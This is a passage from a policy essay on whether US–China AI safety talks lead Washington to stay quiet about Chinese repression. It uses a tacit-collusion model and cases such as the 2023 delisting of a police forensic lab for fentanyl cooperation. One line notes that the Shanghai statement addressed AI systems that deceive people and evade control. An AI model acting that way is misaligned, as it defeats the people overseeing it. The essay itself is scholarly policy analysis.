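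They have not done so at the three meetings since. In Venice they asked governments to "carve out" AI safety from their wider rivalry. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) does mention "privacy-preserving" methods, but these are for checking the claims of developers and governments. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights commissioner, signed it, which suggests that people can sign a text that leaves out repression without being indifferent to it.

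The Shanghai statement dealt with AI systems that deceive people and evade their control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the statement's three requests: proof of safety from developers, red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

In London in April 2026, the scientists turned their attention to the threat of cyberattacks and biological weapons from non-state actors. They wanted developers to verify the identity of people using the most dangerous models and to monitor misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy". That phrase is the closest any of the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London texts comes to addressing civil liberties. None of the four mentions censorship or governments' surveillance of their own citizens.

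Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions define a non-state actor differently. In English, the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines it as actors without government authorisation, whose motives may be ideological. The statement is about serious attacks, so it would be unfair to read it as justifying the arrest of dissidents. But both versions leave out misuse of AI by a government.

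Bessent described his proposed protocol with China in similar terms a month later. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the focus on non-state actors a "mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat". The scientists may have influenced him, but the release of Mythos that April had already given everyone the same reason to worry about hackers.

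The Brookings–Tsinghua agenda comes closer to addressing political speech, but from the government's point of view. Before the official talks in Geneva, Brookings suggested that the two governments discuss deepfakes that interfere in elections or "undermine public confidence in leaders". A faked video of a president ordering an attack could start a war. But Chinese police could also apply that phrase to a satirical video, and the proposal did not mention how to protect satire.

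A different campaign did mention surveillance. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, Robinson and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call warned of "systematic human rights violations", and the organisers suggested a ban on using AI for mass surveillance as one possible red line. Russell's centre at Berkeley helped organise both this campaign and the Ditchley meeting.

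The contrast is less sharp than it appears, because mass surveillance was among the organisers' examples but not in the text that people signed. Chinese scientists could have signed a general sentence on the subject without defying Beijing. In 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, and IDAIS could have repeated that wording. But China's acceptance of it also suggests that a government can easily endorse such wording while intending to carry on as before.

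### The argument over leaving repression out

The dialogues' methods depend on both governments wanting to avoid the same danger. Schneider's mixed teams can work together because an accidental war would be a disaster for both countries. Repression is a deliberate policy, and the government carrying it out does not share its critics' interest in stopping it. If the experts raised Xinjiang, the Chinese team would probably respond with American immigration raids, and the two sides would spend the time meant for discussing nuclear weapons accusing each other.

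The agenda is already wider than accidents. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre wants China and the United States to discuss unemployment, climate forecasting and how to preserve human agency. People who can discuss human agency could also discuss how often a police algorithm flags the wrong person, without naming a country. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that official Chinese "safety" standards also serve censorship, so the word does not set a neutral boundary. Dong, a member of the Chinese team, concedes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that even verification cannot take the politics out of technology completely.

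The risk to the Chinese participants is a better reason for restraint. In 2019 Tsinghua suspended Xu Zhangrun, one of its law professors, after he published essays criticising Xi. Police detained him the following year, and the university dismissed him. A Western scientist who demands a debate on Xinjiang is asking colleagues at the same university either to recite the official position, which would teach the scientist little, or to risk their careers. This explains why a joint statement might avoid the subject, but Western participants need not avoid it at home. Bengio and Hinton signed the Global Call after taking part in IDAIS.

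Supporters of the talks also value access. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, saying that talking is "how we get visibility" into China's AI. But access is just as valuable before every later meeting, so there is never a convenient time to speak about repression.

It is less clear whether speaking out would end the access. Xiao said that more sanctions made the talks harder, which gives participants a reason to want fewer sanctions. But the third round of talks went ahead in October 2020, three months after Washington sanctioned senior Chinese officials over Xinjiang. The experts had not imposed those sanctions, though, and Beijing might be less forgiving of a participant who had campaigned for them.

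Critics can point out that famous visitors give their hosts prestige. When Hinton went to Shanghai in 2025, he met a vice minister of science and the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts do not reveal which AI risks they discussed. The Chinese government got a public meeting with a Nobel laureate and controlled the description of it.

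In return, the scientists may have gained some influence. Xi made his first known mention of losing control of AI in a July 2026 speech, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on that year's World AI Conference. The *Forum* doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as the scientists do, and it doesn't connect Xi's words to the visits. Even so, a flattering photograph would be worth accepting if such visits made a fatal accident slightly less likely.

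Self-censorship is harder to assess because it leaves nothing to quote. Greitens and Truex (2020), in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, surveyed more than 500 academics who study China. About 9% said that Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years and 5% reported difficulty getting a visa, but most thought self-censorship was a concern in their field. AI scientists depend less on visits to China than historians who need its archives do, so the pressure on them may be weaker.

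There is some evidence that participants in AI talks control what outsiders hear. Two people involved in a Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024 asked DefenseScoop (2024) to delay its report until the meeting was over, to "protect the process". Delaying a news story for a few weeks is ordinary diplomacy, and it did not harm any prisoners. But someone could give the same reason for declining to sign a letter about Xinjiang.

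If that habit spread, participants would criticise Beijing less in their other work than they had before, and less than comparable experts who never attended. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Anthropic is at least one counterexample. Its staff took part in the Geneva meetings and one of its researchers signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, yet during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 the company published a report arguing for measures to slow China's AI development. But Anthropic does not sell its models in China, so it has little access to lose compared with an academic who has a joint laboratory in Shanghai.

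## How silence can arise without an agreement

A scientist who avoids mentioning Xinjiang in order to be invited back gives up a small satisfaction now for something worth more later. Governments face the same choice, and two governments can end up silent without ever discussing it. The simple model of repeated choices below illustrates when this can happen. Nobody has measured the quantities in it, and the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

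### Silence as a cartel

Suppose two governments both repress people. In each period, such as a year or the time between two summits, each government either contests the other's repression or stays silent. Contesting brings a government a benefit b, such as approval at home or standing abroad. It does the other government harm c, through lost trade, embarrassment or encouragement to its opponents.

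Suppose b is 3 and c is 4. If only one government contests, it gains 3 and the other loses 4. If both contest, each gains 3 and loses 4, so each ends up 1 worse off than if both had kept quiet. But in any single period, contesting adds 3 to a government's score whatever the other one does, so two governments that dealt with each other only once would both contest.

So whenever c is larger than b, both governments would do better if neither criticized the other. This comparison leaves out their prisoners, who lose whatever protection the criticism gave them, much as customers pay more when two sellers fix prices.

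Firms can jointly keep prices high without ever communicating. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain that each firm only has to expect that undercutting the high price would set off retaliation. In their simplest case, two firms share a market equally. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market's profit once, and then a price war leaves it with no profit. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if the firm gives next period's profit at least half the weight of this period's.

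The condition for silence comes from the same reasoning. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, somewhere between 0 and 1. The period after that has weight d², and so on. Suppose also that one breach ends the silence for good, so that both governments contest in every later period. A government that speaks out gains b now and loses c − b in each period afterwards. The weights of all the later periods add up to d/(1 − d), so silence lasts if

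b ≤ (c − b) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and cancelling leaves

d ≥ b/c

If b is 3 and c is 4, the threshold is 0.75, so silence can last when both governments give the next period at least three-quarters as much weight as the present one.

Apart from patience, d is lower for a leader who will soon leave office and higher when the next period comes sooner. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent interaction among the conditions that help firms collude. Trump and Xi now meet so often that either could respond within weeks if the other broke the silence. Frequent summits would make mutual silence easier to sustain even if nobody at them mentioned AI.

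The threshold also falls as c rises. If the two governments could hurt each other three times as much, c would be 12 and the threshold would be 0.25. A repressive government therefore has a stronger reason to want a truce when criticism does it more damage.

An Australian case resembles diplomatic silence more closely than price-fixing does. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) describes two newspaper publishers, Rural Press and Waikerie, in towns along the Murray River. When Waikerie began selling papers and advertising in Mannum, a town that Rural Press regarded as its own, Rural Press drafted a letter saying that if this continued, it might have to expand into places it had not traditionally served. Waikerie promptly left Mannum. The two publishers stayed out of each other's territory but had not fixed a price.

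Byford and Gans call this kind of cartel "simple and easy to monitor", because each firm only has to notice whether the other has entered its market. It is also hard to prove. The Australian courts fined both publishers, but the investigation began because Waikerie had moved into Rural Press's area and Rural Press had objected in writing. In 2007 the US Supreme Court declined to infer a conspiracy solely from the allegation that regional telephone companies were staying out of one another's areas. Two governments that had never criticised each other's prisons would leave just as little evidence of an agreement.

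### Adding AI cooperation

Now give the two governments something else to lose. Suppose that cooperation on AI is worth V to each of them in every period, and that it too ends for good after a breach. A government that speaks out still has this period's V but none of the later ones, so its loss in each later period grows from c − b to c − b + V. The same steps as before give

d ≥ b/(c + V)

If V is 2, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Governments whose d is between 0.5 and 0.75 would criticise each other if they had no AI talks, but can stay silent once they have them.

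This version assumes the punishment arrives one period late, but an official can stop answering a hotline the same day. If a breach also forfeits the current period's V, the threshold becomes (b − V)/c, which is only 0.25 with these numbers.

The two governments can differ. Suppose that for one of them b is 3 and c is only 1, perhaps because it is a democracy whose voters like to see it stand up to dictators and whose leaders care little about foreign complaints. It has a net gain of 2 when both sides criticise. Its threshold, b/c, is 3, and since d cannot exceed 1, it never stays silent. If V is 4, however, the threshold falls to 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6, and this government can stay silent if d is at least that high.

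The other government might have the opposite figures, with b at 1 and c at 3, and would accept mutual silence at a d of one-third even without AI talks. Since both governments have to accept silence, the talks matter because they change the behaviour of the one with less to fear from criticism. In the traditional view of the two countries, that would be the United States.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1980, first published in 1956) showed why joining two subjects has this effect. It described two games that leave no room for threats when played separately. In the first, the players' interests conflict and neither can force a better result. In the second, both players want the same outcome and will choose it without discussion. Once both games are on the same agenda, one player can threaten to wreck the second unless the other player gives way in the first. If the threat works, the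 player who made it loses nothing, because it never has to be carried out.

A quarrel over Xinjiang resembles the first game, and preventing an accidental war resembles the second. Schelling advises the player under threat to keep the games off the same agenda or, failing that, to give each to a different agent "whose compensation depends only on the outcome of his own game". At the New York talks of September 2026, by contrast, the officials who discussed AI incidents also handled tariffs. An engineer responsible only for the incident channel would have no other issue to bargain with.

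Schelling adds that a player is also safe if he can commit himself in the first game before the threat is made. A law requiring the president to impose a sanction would have this effect, because no American negotiator could offer to withhold it.

Threats of this kind are one form of linkage, but linkage can also work against silence. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) found that adding an issue to a negotiation can make an agreement possible, prevent one, or let one side use its power to gain. Washington could in principle make something Beijing wants conditional on the release of prisoners, and the V that leads to silence in the model would then lead to releases. But Washington would have to want the releases enough to risk the cooperation.

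What counts as a separate issue can also change. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, traced linkage to changes in what governments know and want. Once Beijing saw the hacking abilities of Mythos as a danger, it had more to gain from talks, which raised V in the model. Officials might also come to treat the errors of police algorithms as a question of AI safety. Repression would then be part of the subject of the talks, and no one would have to bargain to put it on the agenda.

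### If the talks survive criticism

If the AI talks instead continue whatever either government says about the other, a government receives V in every period whether or not it speaks out. V therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold returns to b/c. The equal pair's threshold is again 0.75, and the government with b at 3 and c at 1 never stays silent. Cooperation makes silence easier to keep only if it depends on silence, so a government can want AI talks and still object to protecting them with silence.

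In practice nobody knows whether the talks would survive. Let q be the chance that a breach ends them. The threshold is then

d ≥ b/(c + qV)

If b is 3, c is 4 and V is 2, an even chance gives 0.6. Officials act on their own estimate of q. If American officials are certain that Beijing would walk out, they will act as though q were 1, and unless they test that belief, they won't find out if it is wrong. Xi met Trump three days after the chip curbs of November 2026, which is a reason to put q well below 1, at least for export controls.

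Ivaldi and colleagues point out that retaliation deters only if carrying it out would be in the retaliating firm's own interest. This is another reason to doubt the threat, because a Chinese government that permanently cut the incident channel over a speech about Xinjiang would also stop receiving warnings of American accidents.

A short suspension is easier to believe. Suppose that a breach ends the silence permanently but interrupts the AI cooperation for only one period. The condition becomes

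b ≤ cd + d(1 − d)V

With the same numbers, silence lasts if d is about 0.63 or more. Ending the talks forever would have lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5, so cancelling a single round has almost half that effect.

### How both sides could settle on the same silence

Mutual criticism can also last indefinitely past the threshold, even at a d of 0.9, because neither government gains by falling silent alone when both contest in every period. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economic theory identifies the possible outcomes but does not predict which will emerge.

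Schelling studied tacit bargaining, which he defined as bargaining where communication is incomplete or impossible. In one of his informal experiments, pairs of people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 without talking, and could share the money if their two claims came to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 asked for exactly $50. An even split was the one division that each player could expect the other to think of, though nothing in the rules favoured it.

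He concluded that tacit terms must differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree is too hard to recognise. The armies of the Second World War largely kept to "no gas" without negotiating it. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which they could not have settled by guesswork. Once both sides recognise such a limit, it holds partly because neither can be sure of finding another if it breaks.

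A tacit bargain over repression would probably also need a clear rule. Both sides would understand "no sanctions on senior officials" or "presidents do not raise it in public", whereas "criticise us somewhat less" is too vague for anyone to keep to. If so, under such a bargain one whole type of criticism would disappear while other types continued. A gentle decline across all of them would more likely have another cause.

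Silence could arise even if the two governments neither trusted nor resembled each other. Ayson (2008) observes in *Remembering Hedley* that, for Schelling, restraint could grow out of dealings between two hostile powers with little in common. He compares this with the view of Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, that states usually needed some shared history or values first.

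Bull thought, though, that states had reached an understanding on repression long ago. In *Order vs Justice in International Society* (1971), he argued that when governments recognise one another's sovereignty, they enter into a "conspiracy of silence" about the rights of their citizens. Asylum for political refugees and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights soften this silence. Otherwise, the world hears about abuses when some group of states has a policy of raising them, as African governments did with white rule in southern Africa. Bull named Tibetans in China and intellectuals in the Soviet Union among the people whose treatment no prominent group of states had a policy of raising.

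In the model, governments criticise each other until something gives them a reason to stop. If Bull is right, silence is normal and criticism needs explaining, so a year with little criticism between Washington and Beijing is weaker evidence of a bargain than the model implies.

Bull also described how great powers keep order by dominating their own regions and sometimes by imposing their joint will on others. He thought smaller states lost rights as a result. Like the prisoners in the model, these states are harmed by an arrangement between two other parties. But Bull did not conclude that order must always come first. He wrote that where the international order is strong, it can withstand even violent attempts to win justice. An AI channel would be strong in this sense if it could survive a speech about Xinjiang.

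### Where the model breaks down

In the model, each government is a single speaker. But American legislatures, courts and campaign groups contest repression whether or not the president wants them to, which limits what a president can offer. Suppose that American criticism does Beijing 4 units of harm, and that 3 of these come from Congress, judges and activists. The president's silence would spare Beijing only 1. If Beijing gains 3 from criticising the United States, it has no reason to stop in return, unless it values the AI talks enough.

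Beijing might also punish the White House for a law that the president had opposed. A tacit bargain could hardly last long under such punishment, but a president who wanted to save it would have a reason to lobby Congress against the law. The two governments don't face equal pressure, because China's courts and newspapers answer to the Communist Party, so Washington can reasonably hold Beijing responsible for what they say.

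Silence is also harder to observe than a speech. Beijing may not know that American officials drafted a sanction and shelved it, or that they quietly granted a dissident asylum. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, studied firms that see only their own sales and prices. When demand fluctuates enough, a firm cannot tell whether a rival cheated or demand fell, and even a working cartel must go through periods of punishment. Governments could misread each other in the same way. A public row over human rights is therefore compatible with a bargain, since one side may be punishing what it wrongly took to be a breach.

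Finally, b may be close to zero. If a government gains only 0.1 from contesting and c is 4, the threshold is 0.025, and AI cooperation worth 2 lowers it to about 0.017. Almost any government would stay silent in either case. If b is zero, a government gains nothing by speaking, so it will stay silent without any threat. When neither government has anything to gain, their silence reflects shared indifference.

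The Trump administration's wider retreat from human rights diplomacy suggests that it sees little benefit in criticising China's repression. If so, it is unlikely to answer Chinese criticism in kind, and Beijing has little to fear from criticising the United States. A tacit bargain requires both governments to keep quiet, so if China kept criticising American abuses while Washington said nothing about China's, that would point to American indifference rather than a tacit bargain.

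## When human rights measures were exchanged for cooperation

Tacit bargains and indifference leave few records, but in November 2023 American officials lifted a human rights measure and said openly that they wanted China's help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, in return. Fentanyl and similar drugs killed almost 73,000 Americans that year.

### The police laboratory

The measure was an export restriction on the Institute of Forensic Science, a laboratory of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. In May 2020 the Commerce Department announced that it would add the institute and eight Chinese companies to the Entity List for their part in abuses in Xinjiang. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), the formal rule, took effect on 5 June. In it, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security accused the institute and a textile maker of engaging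 in the repression, and seven technology companies of enabling it. One of the institute's four listed addresses was a city police bureau in Xinjiang. American firms that applied for a licence to supply the institute could now expect a refusal for most goods.

Just Security's *Scientists Are Aiding Apartheid in China* describes the institute as an important centre of research on using DNA to tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese, the country's majority. For one paper, researchers tested 27 genetic markers on 10,350 people, 957 of them Uyghurs.

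Drug cooperation faded from late 2021, and Beijing cancelled it in August 2022 to punish Washington for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not because of the listing (Felbab-Brown and Dews, *The fentanyl pipeline and China's role in the US opioid crisis*, 2024). Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at Brookings, explains that Beijing already felt cheated. It had put the whole class of fentanyl drugs under legal control in 2019 and expected Trump to lower tariffs in return, but neither he nor Biden did. When Biden's officials asked for help again, China saw fentanyl as America's problem and thought America should offer something in return for help.

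By the summer of 2023 Beijing had decided to seek the institute's removal from the list in exchange for cooperation. The State Department's top counter-narcotics official, Todd Robinson, at first dismissed the idea. "So just un-listing it isn't going to happen," he said before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing that June, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Admin Vows To 'Make Every Effort' To Cooperate With China*. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made removal a precondition for restarting joint work. Sixteen Republican members of Congress objected in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). They argued that China already had a duty to control precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl, because a UN commission had voted in 2022 to restrict three of them.

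Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November, and the institute came off the list the next day. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no reason and mentions neither fentanyl nor Xinjiang. Its docket number begins with 231114, which suggests that officials had the paperwork ready by 14 November, the day before the meeting.

Officials were more open when reporters and legislators questioned them. State Department spokesman Matt Miller told reporters that day that the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on precursors, and that removal was appropriate given the steps China was willing to take (Ching, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, 2023). In December, Matthew Axelrod of the Commerce Department told a House subcommittee that the listing had been "an impediment to getting China's cooperation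 on fentanyl" (South China Morning Post, *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed*). The White House drug office later defended the decision in writing, citing more than 70,000 deaths and concluding that "the correct decision was made" (Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control, *Questions for the Record*, 2024).

This evidence meets the standard for an explicit exchange, because several named officials tied the removal to something specific in return. A summary of the Woodside summit by ICAS (2023), a Washington research institute, used the words "in exchange for". Beijing preferred to treat the removal as overdue. Yu (2023) wrote in the state-run Global Times article *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* that Washington was rectifying its errors.

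Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, agreed that fentanyl was a grave concern but said the persecution of the Uyghurs was too. Cory Mills, a Republican congressman, worried about the precedent and asked whether Washington would take the telecoms company Huawei off the list if China offered help on climate change. Senators including JD Vance, now the vice president, asked the Biden administration to put the institute back on the list immediately, according to the Office of Senator Hagerty's *Hagerty, Blackburn, Britt, Vance Urge Biden Admin to Return China Lab*. Another group introduced a bill to relist it, according to the Office of Senator Rick Scott.

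At a hearing in January 2024, Commerce official Thea Kendler said that around 100 entities remained on the list over abuses in Xinjiang. According to the transcript from the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2024), she did not explain why the institute had been listed or when officials had decided to remove it. The damage was limited because Washington gave up only one entry. But that entry named a police body accused of committing the abuses, while most of the companies listed with it were accused only of supplying the tools.

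### What Beijing gave in return

The two governments set up a counter-narcotics working group, which first met in January 2024. In August, China announced controls on three fentanyl precursors, its third significant step of this kind since the Woodside summit, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Acting Spokesperson Sean Savett on the PRC’s Announcement* (2024). The UN had restricted the same three chemicals two years earlier, so Washington was partly trading for controls that China was already obliged to impose.

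American overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, and provisional figures for 2025 are below 70,000. If the deal caused even a tenth of the fall in 2024, it saved more than 2,500 lives that year, and many people would accept removing one laboratory from a trade list for that. It is uncertain whether the deal had that effect. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) discusses research suggesting that something, possibly Chinese controls on precursors, disrupted the fentanyl supply from mid or late 2023. She thinks the controls may have contributed to the fall in deaths, along with better treatment and wider use of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. If the disruption began in mid-2023, it preceded the deal.

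Liu also found little public evidence that new Chinese rules had led to sustained prosecutions or closures, but there have been some cases since. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) describes a father and son in Wuhan sentenced to about six years for selling controlled chemicals, after a tip from American drug agents in 2023. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that police arrested 21 people in August 2026 in a joint case with the FBI.

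The cooperation on fentanyl has lasted three years, through a change of president, but Washington has had to keep bargaining for it. Trump imposed tariffs over the drug in February 2025. He modified them that November, and China restricted exports of 13 more chemicals to North America the same month. China added three more in May 2026, soon after Trump's visit to Beijing. Felbab-Brown's account of 2019 and 2022 suggests that Beijing feels free to withdraw its help whenever relations worsen.

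The partnership with the police ministry has also grown beyond drugs. Xinhua reported in August that the United States had handed over two suspects to China during 2026, and that China had returned an American wanted for violent crimes. The two suspects may have been ordinary criminals, but the United States delivered them into the custody of a ministry whose laboratory it had taken off a human rights blacklist three years earlier.

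### Trade status in 1994

Bill Clinton at first used trade to press China on human rights. In May 1993 he ordered that China could keep its "most favoured nation" status, which gave its goods the same low tariffs as those of most other countries, only if it met conditions within a year. China had to allow free emigration and honour an agreement on goods made by prisoners. It also had to make "overall, significant progress" in other areas, such as releasing political prisoners and allowing foreign broadcasts.

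Beijing acted as though it doubted Clinton's threat to revoke China's most-favoured-nation trade status. Police detained several dissidents around the time of Secretary of State Warren Christopher's visit in March 1994. Revoking the status would have raised prices for American shoppers and invited retaliation against American exporters, who lobbied hard to keep it. On 26 May Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the overall progress he had demanded, but he renewed the status and stopped tying it to human rights. He kept the sanctions imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

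Clinton received nothing specific in return. He argued that trade and contact would do more for human rights than isolation, and he wanted Beijing's help over North Korea's nuclear programme. He was abandoning a threat that had largely failed more than making an exchange. In December 1995 a court in Beijing sentenced Wei Jingsheng, China's best-known dissident, to 14 years in prison.

Clinton could drop most of his conditions because he had set them himself, by executive order. The condition on emigration came from a 1974 law, so it stayed in force, and Congress kept debating China's trade status every year. Political prisoners often came up in those debates, which ended only after Congress voted in 2000 to make the status permanent as part of China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

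### Climate diplomacy under Clinton and Kerry

In February 2009, on her first trip as secretary of state, Hillary Clinton told reporters in Seoul that she would keep pressing Beijing on human rights, Tibet and Taiwan, but that this pressure "can't interfere" with work on the economic crisis, climate change and security. Amnesty International and other rights groups protested.

Under Clinton's rule, criticism would give way if it conflicted with cooperation. Her remark may sound like a plea to keep the two separate, but separation would also protect criticism from the needs of cooperation.

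The remark did not lead to the removal of any sanctions, but that autumn Barack Obama postponed meeting the Dalai Lama, Tibet's exiled spiritual leader, until after his own visit to Beijing in November. The Dalai Lama agreed to wait, and they met in February 2010. In December 2009, American and Chinese negotiators clashed at the Copenhagen climate conference, which ended without a binding treaty. The restraint had achieved little and did not last, as Clinton criticised Chinese censorship by name in a January 2010 speech on internet freedom.

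In January 2021, John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, said that Washington would never trade its other disputes with China for progress on climate. That September, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis surrounded by desert. In other words, Beijing would not let Washington limit friendly relations to climate.

Congress was then considering the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without forced labour. Xinjiang produced nearly half of the world's polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, so the bill threatened supplies needed for Kerry's climate goals. Press reports and Republican politicians accused him of lobbying House Democrats to delay it, which the State Department denied. In December a Washington Post columnist reported that the deputy secretary of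 state, Wendy Sherman, had told one of the bill's sponsors that the administration would prefer a more targeted approach. These reports do not prove that anyone offered Beijing a delay, since an official might also have wanted a narrower bill to protect American solar firms.

Any attempt to stop the bill failed. The United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow on 10 November 2021. Both houses of Congress passed the bill by mid-December with almost no opposition, and Biden signed it on 23 December. The climate talks continued until August 2022, when Beijing suspended them, along with cooperation on drug control, because of Pelosi's trip to Taiwan.

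Kerry's case also complicates Schelling's advice to give each negotiation its own agent. When a reporter in Glasgow asked about forced labour, Kerry said this was not his lane. An envoy whose success depends on a single subject has a motive to ask colleagues at home to keep quiet about everything else. The official who runs the AI incident channel could face the same temptation.

### Sanctions held back in 2025

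In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had put on hold a plan to sanction China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security. The sanctions would have been a response to Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telephone networks. According to Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025), current and former officials told the newspaper that the administration did this to protect the détente with Beijing. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) adds that Washington would not enact major new export controls either.

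The sanctions concerned spying, not repression, though the ministry also pursues dissidents. They still show what the administration would give up to keep a truce. Under the October deal, Beijing held off on export licensing for rare earths and magnets, and Washington dropped its threat of 100% tariffs, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025).

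The evidence is weaker than in the forensic institute's case because the officials were anonymous. *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (Axios, 2025) reports that the Treasury declined to comment and that an unnamed American official said trade relations would not compromise national security. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that earlier administrations had also commonly softened their words and actions during economic negotiations with China, and that indictments and visa restrictions remained available.

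Two of the Financial Times' sources said that, beyond the one shelved plan, the White House had given Stephen Miller, its deputy chief of staff, the continuing job of making sure that departments took no action that could threaten the détente. An official who wanted a new sanction over Xinjiang would presumably have to get it past him, and might decide not to propose it.

Washington and Beijing made another part of the October bargain public. In late September the administration had announced a "50% rule", which would extend export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on the Entity List. Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) reported that the administration agreed to delay the rule for a year and Beijing postponed its latest controls on rare earths. Because the rule applied to the whole list, the delay also spared subsidiaries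 of companies listed over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The negotiators were probably thinking about chips, but they left a human rights measure weaker than it would have been in return for the postponement of rare-earth controls.

In June 2026 the administration held back again. A panel of officials had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms to the Entity List, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration did not proceed because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

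### What a president can trade

In these cases, Washington gave up or postponed only measures that the president controlled. Bill Clinton had set his conditions by executive order, Obama chose when to see the Dalai Lama, and the officials who vote on the Entity List work for the president. The emigration condition of 1974 and the forced-labour law of 2021 survived because only Congress could repeal them. That is why the institute's critics wanted to relist it by statute.

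A law still depends on someone to enforce it. Congress passed a ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok with large majorities from both parties, and Trump declined to enforce it. Even a president who enforces a law can often choose when. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer who had stolen the company's AI secrets. The law makes these sanctions mandatory, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains, but they came about nine months after a jury convicted Ding. They fell between Xi's visit to Washington and the Shenzhen summit, which went ahead.

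China has found a way to resist US laws that presidents cannot bargain away. In August 2026 it barred Chinese entities from doing business with seven American companies and organisations, six of them because of their involvement in sanctions over Xinjiang. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), China had never before penalised firms for helping to enforce the US forced-labour law. It also forbade Chinese firms to cooperate with American compliance and certification bodies. If auditors cannot inspect factories, importers will find it harder to prove that their goods were not made with forced labour. That could keep more goods out of the United States or persuade companies to lobby for weaker enforcement.

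Xi still came to Washington the following month and agreed to the AI incident channel. Within about seven weeks in 2026, Beijing openly retaliated on trade over a human rights law, left the AI talks alone, and expanded AI cooperation.

Beijing has sacrificed cooperation on a shared danger before. In August 2022 it suspended talks on climate change, which threatens China as well, over a trip to Taiwan that Biden's own officials had tried to discourage. This makes a Chinese threat to leave the AI talks easier to believe. But Beijing had not ended the climate talks over the forced-labour law, which it had protested against and which had been in force for six weeks by then. If an American government kept silent about Xinjiang to protect its AI talks, a dispute like the one over Taiwan could still end them.

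No documented exchange has yet involved AI safety. The Woodside summit produced both the forensic institute's removal and the agreement to hold AI talks, but ICAS listed them as separate items, and the officials who defended the removal cited fentanyl. The measures held back in 2025 protected a trade truce, and there was no official AI dialogue at the time. DeepSeek's case comes closest, since the two governments had discussed an AI protocol in Beijing only a month earlier. But Stan attributes the delay to a general wish to avoid friction, and a listing of DeepSeek might have had nothing to do with human rights.

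An exchange of this kind would be easy to arrange. The US put SenseTime and CloudWalk, two Chinese companies known for facial recognition, on the Entity List in 2019 and 2020 respectively over the repression in Xinjiang. If Beijing made their removal a condition of sharing AI safety test results, Washington could present the delisting as a technical step. The committee that removed the police laboratory could approve it by a unanimous vote, without having to give a reason in the notice.

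## Whether criticism has fallen as AI talks have grown

AI talks could encourage silence about repression even though nobody has documented a deal trading one for the other. If the talks have this effect, American criticism of China should have fallen as they developed. It has fallen sharply since 2023, but mostly in 2025, when the two governments had no working AI dialogue.

### What each government published after six summits

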